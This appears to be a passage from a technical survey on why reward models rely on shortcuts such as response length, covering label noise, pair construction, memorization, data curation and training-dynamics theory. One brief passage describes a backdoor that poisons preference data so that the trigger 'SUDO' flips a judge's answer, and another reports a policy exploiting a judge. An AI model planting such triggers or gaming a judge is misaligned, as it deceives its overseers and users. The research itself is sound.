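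There is some evidence that real annotators also favour longer text. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so the lawyers' choices could not show whether they were responding to quality or length. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their pairs again, with a new version of the weaker document that was longer than the stronger one. They preferred the stronger document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

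If length hurt the stronger document in the second round as much as it had helped in the first, about two thirds of that document's original advantage over chance was associated with length. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of roughly 44% to 94%. Yang and colleagues decline to call the whole effect a bias because the extra words may also have improved the weaker documents.

Medical preference data can be compared with an outside standard. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning responses to clinical cases were systematically longer than the losing ones and tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria.

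### Random label errors

Annotators also make mistakes unrelated to length. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier answers. They picked the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had first called it slightly better.

If each person has a stable preference and each judgement departs from it independently, those figures imply error rates of about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for weak ones. Even a judge that always predicted each person's stable preference would then match only about 85% of the labels for strong preferences and 71% of those for weak ones. These estimates are rough, because a switch to "about the same" counted as a change and the figures come from only ten people.

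Errors of this kind limit the score that sound assessment can reach, but they don't make length any more useful to a judge that assesses perfectly. Suppose the better response is longer in 800 of the 1,000 pairs, and the 200 labelling mistakes fall at random. Picking the longer response then matches 680 labels. Perfect assessment matches 80% of the labels whether the better response is longer or shorter, so knowing the lengths does not help, and the loss stays at 0.500.

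Real judges do not assess responses perfectly, though. If longer responses tend to be better, a judge can use length to correct some of its own mistakes, and the weaker its assessment, the more length helps. A judge can therefore have good reason to use a shortcut even when the errors in the labels are random, but the reason is its own weak assessment.

### Traces of how the pairs were made

A cue can also enter the data without any annotator favouring it. One cheap way to build preference pairs is to take every chosen response from a larger model and every rejected response from a smaller one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* analyses how this affects a stylistic habit such as bold type.

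Suppose the larger model uses bold type in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. Consider a rule that picks the response with bold type and guesses when both or neither have it. If the two models write independently, the rule matches the label with probability

$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

With shares of 90% and 30%, the rule is right 80% of the time. If the smaller model uses more bold type, the opposite rule works equally well, so accuracy depends only on the size of the gap between the shares. The same holds for every habit on which the two models differ, and collecting more pairs from the same two models does not shrink any of the gaps.

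Some gaps don't show up in an overall count. If the larger model uses more headings than the smaller one in mathematics but fewer in coding, the two differences may cancel across the whole set. A judge that can tell mathematics from coding can still use a separate rule for each subject.

Drawing the responses from many models weakens these cues, because a model that often uses bold type will write the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others. But it cannot remove a cue that correlates with quality across models. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, length will still predict the label no matter how many models contribute.

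These cues were strong in real pairs. The simple classifier mentioned earlier used eleven formatting features of grade-school mathematics solutions, but not their length. It scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where guessing would score 50%. When two Qwen models wrote the responses, the chosen one was longer in 82% of cases, compared with 55% in the original set, which had responses from many models.

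The researchers also trained small language models on the pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the model without a separate judge and treats the increase in a response's likelihood during training as its reward. With pairs from two models, the chosen response got the higher reward about 27 percentage points more often than with the original set, yet the resulting models were worse. OLMo2-1B, for example, gained an average of 4.80 points across four benchmarks when trained on the original data but lost 0.14 points when trained on the two-model data.

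We would expect better fit and worse results if training had taught these models to recognise which model wrote a response. But the sets differ in other ways. A language model judged which response was better in the original set, while the larger model won automatically in the two-model sets. Responses from a model with four billion parameters may also be easy to tell from those of a model with 0.6 billion. The researchers did not run the direct test, which would have been to remove the stylistic cues and train again. They did build a set from nine models, still without a judge. Average scores improved for three of the four models they trained, with Gemma2-2B's gain rising from 0.82 to 2.00 points, but stayed well below those from the original data.

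Someone can also plant a cue on purpose, in a backdoor attack, by tampering with the training data so that a trigger word in the prompt reverses the judge's preference. The cause of the reversal is clearly in the data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* gives an example in which the trigger word "SUDO" makes the judge prefer Georgia to California as the state that grows the most peaches.

### What reward models memorize

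The most detailed study of what judges take from human labels is by Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They wanted to know which pairs a judge gets right only if it has trained on them. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, compares judges that trained on a pair with judges that did not:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair left out}\big]$$

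A pair scores 0.5 if judges trained on it give its label an average probability of 0.9 and judges not trained on it give 0.4. The score is near zero when the pair follows a rule the judge has learned elsewhere, because the judge gets it right whether or not it trained on that pair. Pairs that break such a rule score high because the judge has to learn them as exceptions, so the high-scoring pairs show which rules the judge has learned.

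For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 scalar reward models, each on a different subset of the pairs. Each pair was missing from five of the subsets. They left out all of a person's pairs together, so that a model could not learn someone's tastes in training and apply them to the pairs it had not seen.

PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people in 38 countries, who scored responses from 21 models. The English-language part of COMMUNITY, which the study used, has 137,000 pairs from people in India and the United States, with all responses written by one model, Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers described each response by 84 features, such as length, emotion and whether it complied with the request, and added what the datasets record about the people and the models. They then trained a small neural network to predict memorization from these features and measured how much each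 one contributed.

In PRISM, the most important feature was which model had written the response. The judges favoured some models over others, in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of at least 0.81). On pairs where a usually popular model lost, the judges did much worse if they had not trained on that pair. They seem to have learned to recognise good models by their style and memorised the exceptions. This is reasonable for the models in PRISM, since some do write better responses, but it would help little with a model that wasn't among those 21.

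In COMMUNITY every response has the same author, so the judges could not use this cue. But they did badly on new pairs from people with at most a secondary education, although they never saw anyone's education level. Nearly all of these people were recruited in a second wave, which the dataset's makers had used to reach less educated participants. Their English and their topics did not distinguish them from the other participants. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the judges were memorizing a trace that the recruitment left in the data. I am less sure, because noisier labels in the second wave would produce the same pattern. Judges can only memorize random labels, which does not help them on new pairs.

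The results for length match what the data view predicts. The judges usually got a pair right without having trained on it when the chosen response was longer or more complex than the rejected one, but they had to memorize the pair when the chosen response was shorter. A separate analysis of PRISM found that the most heavily memorized pairs had very short chosen responses, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the judges predicted that people would prefer the response that did what the user asked, and had to memorize the cases where people preferred a refusal.

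The remaining finding is harder to interpret. Judges memorized easy pairs, where people strongly preferred one response, more than close ones. On PRISM pairs the judges had trained on, the probability they gave the label rose with the strength of the preference, but it barely changed on pairs they had not trained on. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since an ideal judge would use general rules for obvious cases and memorize only the subtle ones. They suggest that widening the margin on easy pairs is a safe way to reduce the loss. However, the loss for PRISM included the strength of each preference, which may account for part of the effect. The effect also appeared in COMMUNITY, where the loss had no such term, but the researchers had to estimate the strength of preference there from other people's choices.

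These judges were small, built on a language model with one billion parameters. A partial repeat on PRISM with a three-billion-parameter model gave closely matching results, but that is little evidence about much larger models. The researchers also trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on new pairs peaked after one, so their judges probably memorized more than a developer's would. The score for each left-out pair is noisy because it was estimated from only five judges. The results are also only associations, because nobody changed the length of a response to test whether that changed the judge's choice.

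Even so, comparing the datasets gives good evidence that the data matter. The same kind of judge, trained in nearly the same way, learned the authors' styles from data in which the authors varied, and differences between groups of people from data in which the authors did not.

### Better pairs as the remedy

If the preference pairs are at fault, the obvious response is to fix them. The largest public attempt is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million.

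They began with a small set of pairs that people checked carefully, using search engines for factual claims and running code. They trained a judge and, for each checked pair it got wrong, retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Language models labelled these new pairs, guided by similar human-labelled examples. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. An automatic stage then handled the rest, using the judge from the earlier rounds and a second judge trained only on human-checked pairs.

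The checking made a large difference. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting judge. In a smaller test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the judge's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, from 71.0. Labels from annotators who also had guidelines for each pair raised it by 1.1 points, and labels from those who could use search engines and other tools raised it by 3.2. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in discarded pairs also helped, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

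RM-Bench tests for stylistic shortcuts by varying the style of the two responses separately from their correctness. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of an older Skywork judge and three of the new ones.

| | Better response has the fancier style | Similar styles | Worse response has the fancier style |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older judge, Llama-3.1-8B** | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| **New judge, Llama-3.1-8B** | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
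| **New judge, Qwen3-8B** | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| **New judge, Qwen3-0.6B** | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |

With the same base model, the new data raised accuracy in the hardest column by 37 points, which strongly supports the view that the data are the cause. But the three new judges differ by up to 32 points in that column, even though they all trained on the same 26 million pairs and two of them are the same size. Better pairs evidently help some models much more than others.

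The base model can introduce its own biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared judges built on Llama and Gemma and found differences in how they scored words related to agency (roughly, individual achievement) and communion (ties to other people). More preference data narrowed the difference, but it was still striking in some judges after more than 630,000 preferences. Those judges were trained with a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its biases too.

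The automatic stage of the Skywork method could also keep labels based on shortcuts, because it accepted a pair without further checks whenever the current judge already favoured the labelled winner. If the judge and the original annotator both chose the winner by length, the pair passed.

Correcting for length can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, on grade-school mathematics. Each judge compared an incorrect solution of about 184 words with a correct one that was either about as long or padded to about 477 words. Padding the correct solution made an older judge more accurate but several newer ones less accurate, and these sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. Fein and colleagues trace the newer judges' drop in accuracy to data that developers had curated to remove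 the preference for long responses.

Fixing known problems also does not prevent new ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) recorded how a policy exploited a judge, built about 15,000 pairs to correct those faults, and added them to the original 30,000. A policy trained against the new judge exploited it too, mostly in different ways. A finite set of pairs can remove the correlation between the label and the cues its makers know about, for instance by including ties or pairs in which the longer response loses, but other cues remain correlated with the label.

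### Whether length is spurious

Several researchers who work on length bias doubt that a judge should always ignore length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing the bias, but concedes that people often value detail, which takes space, and that users sometimes ask for a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a case where removing the bias did harm. When Bu and colleagues balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in 2025, their judge relied less on length, but its overall accuracy fell. Its failures more than doubled on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

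That drop in accuracy is inconclusive, because accuracy here means agreement with the disputed labels. If annotators favour length for bad reasons, a judge that stops favouring length will agree with them less often.

Whether length is spurious depends on what the judge is for. If it is meant to predict which response people will choose, anything that influences their choice is legitimate evidence, and the judge that outputs 0.94 in the 1,000-pair example is using that evidence well. If it is meant to identify the better response, anyone who calls length spurious has to show that it affects the labels without making responses better.

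Separating length from quality is fairly easy in mathematics, because padding a correct solution leaves it correct. Fein and colleagues ask only that extra words not lead a judge to prefer a wrong answer, not that the judge ignore length in general. The separation is harder for legal memos, because a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one missed, and it is hard to add 500 words without adding any analysis.

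It also matters whether people would stand by their choices. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public compares chatbots, notes that stylistic effects are hard to separate from real preferences and often reflect ordinary human judgement, not labelling errors. It adds that some users may vote based on length, tone or formatting without reading both responses carefully. Those users might change their votes if they looked again. The Skywork annotators produced more useful labels when they had guidelines and could check facts, which suggests that a more careful reader would change at least some quick judgements.

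In the 1,000-pair example, annotators wrongly chose the longer response in 160 pairs. These choices count as mistakes only because the example defines them that way. In a real dataset, someone would have to reread the pairs to decide whether the labels were wrong.

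## The case that the learning algorithm is the cause

The preference data can explain why a judge uses length when length helps it predict the labels, but not why it would rely on length when assessing the responses would predict the labels better. Neural networks can behave this way because gradient descent (training by repeated small adjustments that reduce the loss) favours some features for reasons unrelated to how well they predict. This would help explain why the new Skywork judges differed so much in their resistance to style, although they all trained on the same pairs.

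The central experiments date from 2023 and used small models that classified images or lists of numbers. Researchers have since tested parts of the theory on language models, including a few judges.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could vary a feature's predictivity and its availability separately. Each example belongs to one of two classes, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$, and has two hidden numbers, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut feature $z_s$. Both tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other. A feature's predictivity is how often its sign matches the class:

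$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \text{sign}(z_i)\big)$$

The network does not see these two numbers directly. It sees a list of 100 numbers, which the researchers made by placing each feature along its own random direction $w_i$ and adding the results:

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

The factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are the amplifications. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut a larger part of the input, and so more available, but adds no information, because a network could cancel the increase with a smaller weight. Nesting also changes availability, by first passing a feature through one or more random network layers so that recovering the feature takes more computation.

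Even an ideal classifier gives the shortcut some weight when the two features are correlated. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how far a network's reliance on the shortcut exceeded the ideal. They tested each network on 900 combinations of the two features and scored its reliance from −1, if its answers followed only the core feature, to +1, if they followed only the shortcut. The shortcut bias is then

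$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

In the main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut was equally or less predictive but more amplified. When the two were equally predictive, the networks relied more heavily on whichever was more available. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In one example, the bias was 0.53. With a shortcut predictivity of 0.85 and the correlation the researchers used, an ideal classifier weights the core feature about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut.

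The bias grew with the number of layers. Networks that could only compute weighted sums of their inputs showed little of it, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Networks also relied more on a feature with little nesting than on one with a lot when both were equally amplified.

Image classifiers showed a similar bias. When the colours of a circle and a square both predicted the label, a standard classifier favoured the circle, which was larger, even if its colour was less predictive. In pictures of birds against land or water backgrounds, classifiers relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Removing the background's colour made them rely more on the bird.

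### Why a network learns some features first

The theoretical explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In an extremely wide network this function stays almost constant during training, which makes the course of training possible to calculate. The kernel divides the patterns a network can learn into independent components, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$. Under squared-error loss, the share of a component that the network has yet to learn after time $t$ is

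$$e^{-\eta \lambda t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the shortcut's eigenvalue is four times the core feature's. By the time the network has learned 99% of the shortcut component, it has learned only 68% of the core one.

Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to compare how sensitive a two-layer network is to each feature. Amplification makes no difference if the network is linear. If it has ReLU units, a common kind that replaces negative numbers with zero, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut whenever

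$$\alpha_s \mu_s > \alpha_c \mu_c$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's average distance from the boundary between the classes. This distance rises with the feature's predictivity. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the averages are about 1.04 and 1.28, so amplifying the shortcut by about a quarter would make the model more sensitive to it than to the more predictive feature. The theorem gives only the direction of the bias. The difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative and may be tiny, and the proof assumes that examples of the same class barely vary.

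Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped that last assumption. They studied linear networks on data that fall into clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. The shortcut also keeps more influence after training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles and every cluster has variance $\sigma^2$, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has size

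$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the examples and $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ is the distance of its centre from zero. Take one cluster with 45% of the examples and another with 5%, both centred at distance 1. With a variance of 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the larger cluster has more than six times the influence. With a variance of 0.01 they are 0.98 and 0.83.

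In this account, the data are also part of the cause, since the shortcut has the larger eigenvalue only because more examples contain it. The formula also describes the best linear fit under squared error, so any algorithm that found this fit would rely on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond the ideal as bias, so they would not call this bias.

Lim and colleagues also measured availability in a pretrained image classifier, as the alignment between a set of labels and the kernel's top eigenfunctions. Shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels on two standard datasets. But the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at the network's eventual predictions, so this is a weaker test than a forecast made in advance.

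Real networks change the features they compute as they train, so a constant kernel is a simplification. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models this change as a game in which each training example pushes the network toward the core feature or the shortcut, and pushes that reduce the loss grow stronger. In this model, computing each update from the whole training set favours the shortcut, while computing it from small random batches favours the core feature. In experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches did reduce the shortcut bias. The network learned colour before the digit itself, and adding random noise to the images increased the bias, although the noise was unrelated to the label. The theory assumes that the network contains separate parts for the two features, which may not be true of a language model. If the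 result does carry over, a developer could make a judge rely less on length by using smaller batches, without changing the pairs or the loss.

### A shortcut that beats a perfect feature

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed every statistical reason to use the shortcut. Each of their examples is a list of 300 numbers. One number always equals the label, +1 or −1. Another is the shortcut, which matches the label 90% of the time before the researchers multiply it by ten. The other 298 are random noise.

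They trained a linear model, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, on 1,000 of these examples. They then tested it on new examples in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. A model that used only the perfect number would have scored 100% on both sets. The trained model scored 100% on the training set and under 40% on the test set, even after 50,000 passes through the data. It got about 90% of the test examples right when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% when it did not.

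Many sets of weights classify the training examples perfectly. With the logistic loss used here, which the Bradley-Terry method also uses, gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution. Among the sets of weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, this is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

The perfect number needs a weight of 1 to reach that margin, so using it alone gives a sum of squared weights of 1. The shortcut is ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 is enough, which gives a sum of 0.01. But the shortcut points the wrong way on the exceptions, leaving them with a margin of −1. The model can memorize them through the noise. Each exception has its own random pattern of noise, and many tiny weights that match this pattern raise its score a lot while hardly affecting other examples. Lifting $k$ exceptions from −1 to 1 with $d$ noise numbers adds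 roughly $4k/d$ to the sum. For five exceptions and 300 noise numbers this is 0.07, so the shortcut plus memorization gives a much smaller sum than the perfect number, even after allowing for some disturbance to the other examples. The experiment had about 100 exceptions, and the solution with the smallest sum gives some weight to the perfect number, the shortcut and the noise.

The theorem in the paper sets out when the shortcut will contribute more than the perfect feature:

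- The training set is large enough, and fewer than a tenth of its examples are exceptions.
- The input has many dimensions compared with the number of exceptions.
- The shortcut's scale is large enough, by a standard that rises with the number of dimensions per exception.

The result then holds with high probability. It can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, so an overly flexible model is not the explanation.

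### Equal margins as a remedy

A model that uses only the perfect feature gives every example the same margin. A model that uses the shortcut gives most examples a large margin and the exceptions a smaller one. Puli and colleagues therefore proposed margin control, which changes the loss so that very large margins no longer pay. One version adds a penalty on the size of the model's output $f(x)$:

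$$\mathcal{L} = \log\big(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\big) + \lambda\, |f(x)|^2$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They proved that in their artificial task, a linear model with exactly equal margins must rely only on the perfect feature if there are more examples than dimensions.

They tested four such losses on two image tasks and on CivilComments, where a language model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. The table shows each method's accuracy, in percent, on the group of examples where it did worst. They tuned the methods on data with the shortcut marked for the first two columns, but not for the last two.

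| | Standard loss, shortcut marked | Margin control, shortcut marked | Standard loss, unmarked | Margin control, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hair colour (CelebA)** | 72.8 | 79.4–82.8 | 57.5 | 70.3–76.7 |
| **Bird type (Waterbirds)** | 70.8 | 75.9–80.5 | 69.1 | 74.5–78.7 |
| **Toxic comments (CivilComments)** | 60.1 | 67.8–69.9 | 60.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

All four losses beat the standard one on every task, though each figure averages only two runs. On the hair-colour task, changing only the standard method's learning rate and weight decay (a pull toward smaller weights) moved its accuracy on the worst group by more than 20 points. The examples and labels stayed the same, so these differences come from the training method.

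Lim and colleagues argue that the preference for large margins is only part of the problem. As the penalty grows, a linear model's boundary approaches the one it would learn from squared error, which can still rely on the shortcut. This is compatible with Puli and colleagues' result, because in their artificial task one input equals the label exactly, and a model trained with squared error would also learn to use it. In the clustered data, the core feature varies between examples, so using it alone does not produce equal margins. Margin control is therefore a less certain remedy for judges, because sound assessment does not match every preference label.

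### Availability inside a judge

A judge can detect the length of a response in one pass, and every additional word adds to the cue, which resembles amplification. Checking a calculation takes many steps, each dependent on the one before, which resembles nesting. A judge might then learn to use length first, even if checking the calculation predicted the labels better.

The closest measurement in real judges comes from Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*. They found that the Bradley-Terry loss gives some pairs much larger updates than others for reasons unrelated to the judge's error. If $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the judge's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, the update to its final scoring layer has size

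$$\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big)\,\lVert h^+ - h^- \rVert$$

The size of each update depends on how wrong the judge is and on the distance between its internal representations of the two responses. A refusal and a harmful answer are far apart, so that pair produces a large update. Two programs that differ by one fatal error are close together, so their pair produces a small update even when the judge ranks them wrongly. Among pairs on which the judge was similarly wrong, the size of the update to the whole model still rose with this distance. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest updates.

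Xie and colleagues then rescaled each pair's loss to cancel the effect of distance. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points in all four combinations of model and dataset. This is good evidence that the standard update limited what these judges learned from the same labels. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because distance describes a whole pair, not a particular cue such as length. On the RM-Bench pairs where the worse response has the fancier style, one judge's accuracy rose only from 29.5% to 32.5%, well below the 50% it would get by guessing.

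Changing how a judge computes its score can matter much more. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared scalar reward models with the implicit, likelihood-based reward that DPO uses. They trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement, and the rejected ones expressed disagreement.

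The scalar and implicit models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrased versions, the scalar models still got every pair right, but the implicit models got only about 2% right. The implicit models had evidently learned which words to favour, while the scalar models had learned something closer to agreement.

The scalar models' success also shows that a max-margin solution need not be a shortcut. Razin and colleagues proved that if training changes only the final scoring layer, the judge will eventually rank a new pair correctly whenever the max-margin solution does. In the models they tested, that solution ranked 97% to 100% of the paraphrased pairs correctly, because the pretrained representations already separated agreement from disagreement. After training on general conversations, however, the implicit models matched or outperformed the scalar models on mathematics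 and code.

### Where the theory does not fit judges

Several assumptions behind the max-margin theorem fail for a language model fine-tuned briefly on noisy labels. Annotators make mistakes, so no feature determines the label. The theorem also requires a shortcut to match more than 90% of the labels, but length matches only 80% in the 1,000-pair example. The theorem might still describe a stronger cue, such as the style of the model that wrote the chosen response.

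The linear model also trained for much longer, making 50,000 passes through its data, whereas developers often train judges for only one or a few. Judges therefore have less opportunity to memorize exceptions, though real reward models do memorize some after three passes. Stopping early does not necessarily help, because under the kernel account a network that stops early has learned more of the shortcut than of the slower feature.

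Neither theory describes GRPO. The kernel results and the experiments with artificial data also mostly concern networks that start from random weights, whereas a judge starts from a language model that has already learned a lot about text.

### What pretraining changes

Pretraining can make valid features easier to use, but a model may be able to detect a feature long before it relies on it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa, an early language model, on 1 million to 1 billion words. They then fine-tuned each version on sentences that fitted two rules equally well. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as the sentence's length or whether it contained "the".

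Models with little pretraining could already detect the grammatical features, but they followed the superficial rules. Only the standard RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, preferred grammar with some regularity, and it needed few or no counterexamples to do so reliably.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively when a target feature was present in the prompt and negatively when it was absent. A spurious feature accompanied the target, except in a chosen share of prompts (the counterexamples), where it appeared alone. When the target was very easy to detect, GPT-2 needed no counterexamples to ignore the spurious feature. For three harder targets, it needed them in 1%, 5% and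 50% of the prompts.

Cruz and colleagues used small models and artificial tasks, and they left out runs in which training failed. Their result still suggests that a few conflict pairs may be enough when a judge can already assess the responses easily, but that a great many may be needed when the judge cannot. The conflict pairs would also have to favour assessment, and in the 1,000-pair example half of them favour length.

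Later training can also change which cues a model tends to follow. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 with prompts containing examples that fitted more than one rule. Both versions generally followed a sentence's sentiment rather than its length. On tasks that compared two texts, the base version tended to follow superficial cues such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to follow meaning. Because the models learned these rules from the prompt, the experiment does not show what fine-tuning on the same examples would have done.

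*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why pretraining has this effect. In the simple kind of linear network it studies, fine-tuning selects the solution with the lowest total penalty among those that fit the new data. Reusing a feature that pretraining used heavily adds a smaller penalty. How much smaller depends on the scale of the network's initial weights, and at some scales pretraining makes no difference. The theory assumes that fine-tuning fits the data perfectly, which is unlikely in a short run on noisy labels.

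This account does not imply that pretraining favours sound assessment. A language model has to track style and formatting to predict the next word, so pretraining should also make those features easy for a judge to use.

Experiments on larger language models show that the training method still matters after pretraining. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) reports tests of Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, trained to write responses rather than judge them. On one instruction-following task, with a spurious cue in 90% of the training data, average accuracy was 32.9% after training to imitate example answers, 37.1% after DPO and 39.9% after KTO, a related preference method. Larger models were not consistently better.

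Writing a critique could make it easier for a generative judge to assess a response soundly, since it can check a calculation one step at a time. But the judge may skip the steps if an easier cue predicts the answer. In the synthetic experiments of *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), some prompts contained particular numbers that correlated with the solution. Throughout training, the models relied less on their intermediate steps when those numbers were present.

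## The case that accuracy rewards favour sound assessment

The fourth view is that an accuracy reward favours sound assessment even though it doesn't score the critique. A judge that checks the responses properly should match the label more often than one that doesn't, so sound critiques should earn more reward on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned this argument into a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They wrote it for models that reason to a final answer in mathematics, but it applies equally to a judge that writes a critique and then a verdict.

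### The theorem

Take one question and all the answers a model might give to it. Let $p_c$ be the share of answers whose reasoning is correct, by which Wen and colleagues mean accurate and complete. Correct reasoning reaches the rewarded answer with probability $\alpha$, and incorrect reasoning reaches it with probability $\beta$. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Correct reasoning succeeds more often, so $\alpha > \beta$. Wen and colleagues expect this because pretraining on a vast amount of text teaches a model which conclusions follow from which arguments.
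- The GRPO group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values, and its rewards are not all the same.

The proof is short. The average reward is

$$\mu = p_c\,\alpha + (1-p_c)\,\beta$$

An answer with reward $R$ gets an advantage of $(R-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Answers with correct reasoning earn $\alpha$ on average, so their average advantage is $(\alpha-\mu)/\sigma$. For the others it is $(\beta-\mu)/\sigma$. Substituting the expression for $\mu$ gives

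$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{incorrect}] = \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, the first is positive and the second is negative, so GRPO on average makes correct reasoning more likely. Because every reward is 0 or 1, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$.

In an earlier example, 60% of a judge's critiques were sound and always led to the right verdict, while the rest were flawed and led to it half the time, by chance. The mean reward $\mu$ is then 0.8 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.4. A critique gets an advantage of +0.5 if its verdict is right and −2 if it is wrong, so sound critiques average +0.5 and flawed ones average −0.75.

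Wen and colleagues expect the effect to strengthen as training continues, because better reasoning should raise $\alpha$ and lower $\beta$. They also acknowledge that the first assumption can fail, because a bias left over from pretraining may happen to produce right answers, and training may then reinforce it.

The proof holds for any division of the answers into two groups, because it does not depend on what "correct" means. It shows that GRPO favours whichever group succeeds more often. Wen and colleagues themselves replace "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short" to explain why models write longer reasoning as training proceeds. The proof would also apply to a judge's critiques divided into those that compare lengths and those that don't. The theorem therefore supports sound assessment only to the extent that sound assessment matches the labels better than the alternatives do.

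### Evidence from mathematics

A common measure of mathematical ability, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts reaches the right answer. Earlier work had found that a base model, before any reinforcement learning, often catches up with the trained version on this measure when K is large. Some researchers concluded that training only helps a model find answers it could already reach. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's right answers came from bad reasoning, so they proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its chain of thought (the written reasoning) is also correct. If $D$ of $G$ sampled attempts meet both conditions, then

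$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

Suppose a model makes ten attempts, gets four right answers, and reasons correctly in only one of those four. Its Pass@5 is 0.98, but its CoT-Pass@5 is 0.50.

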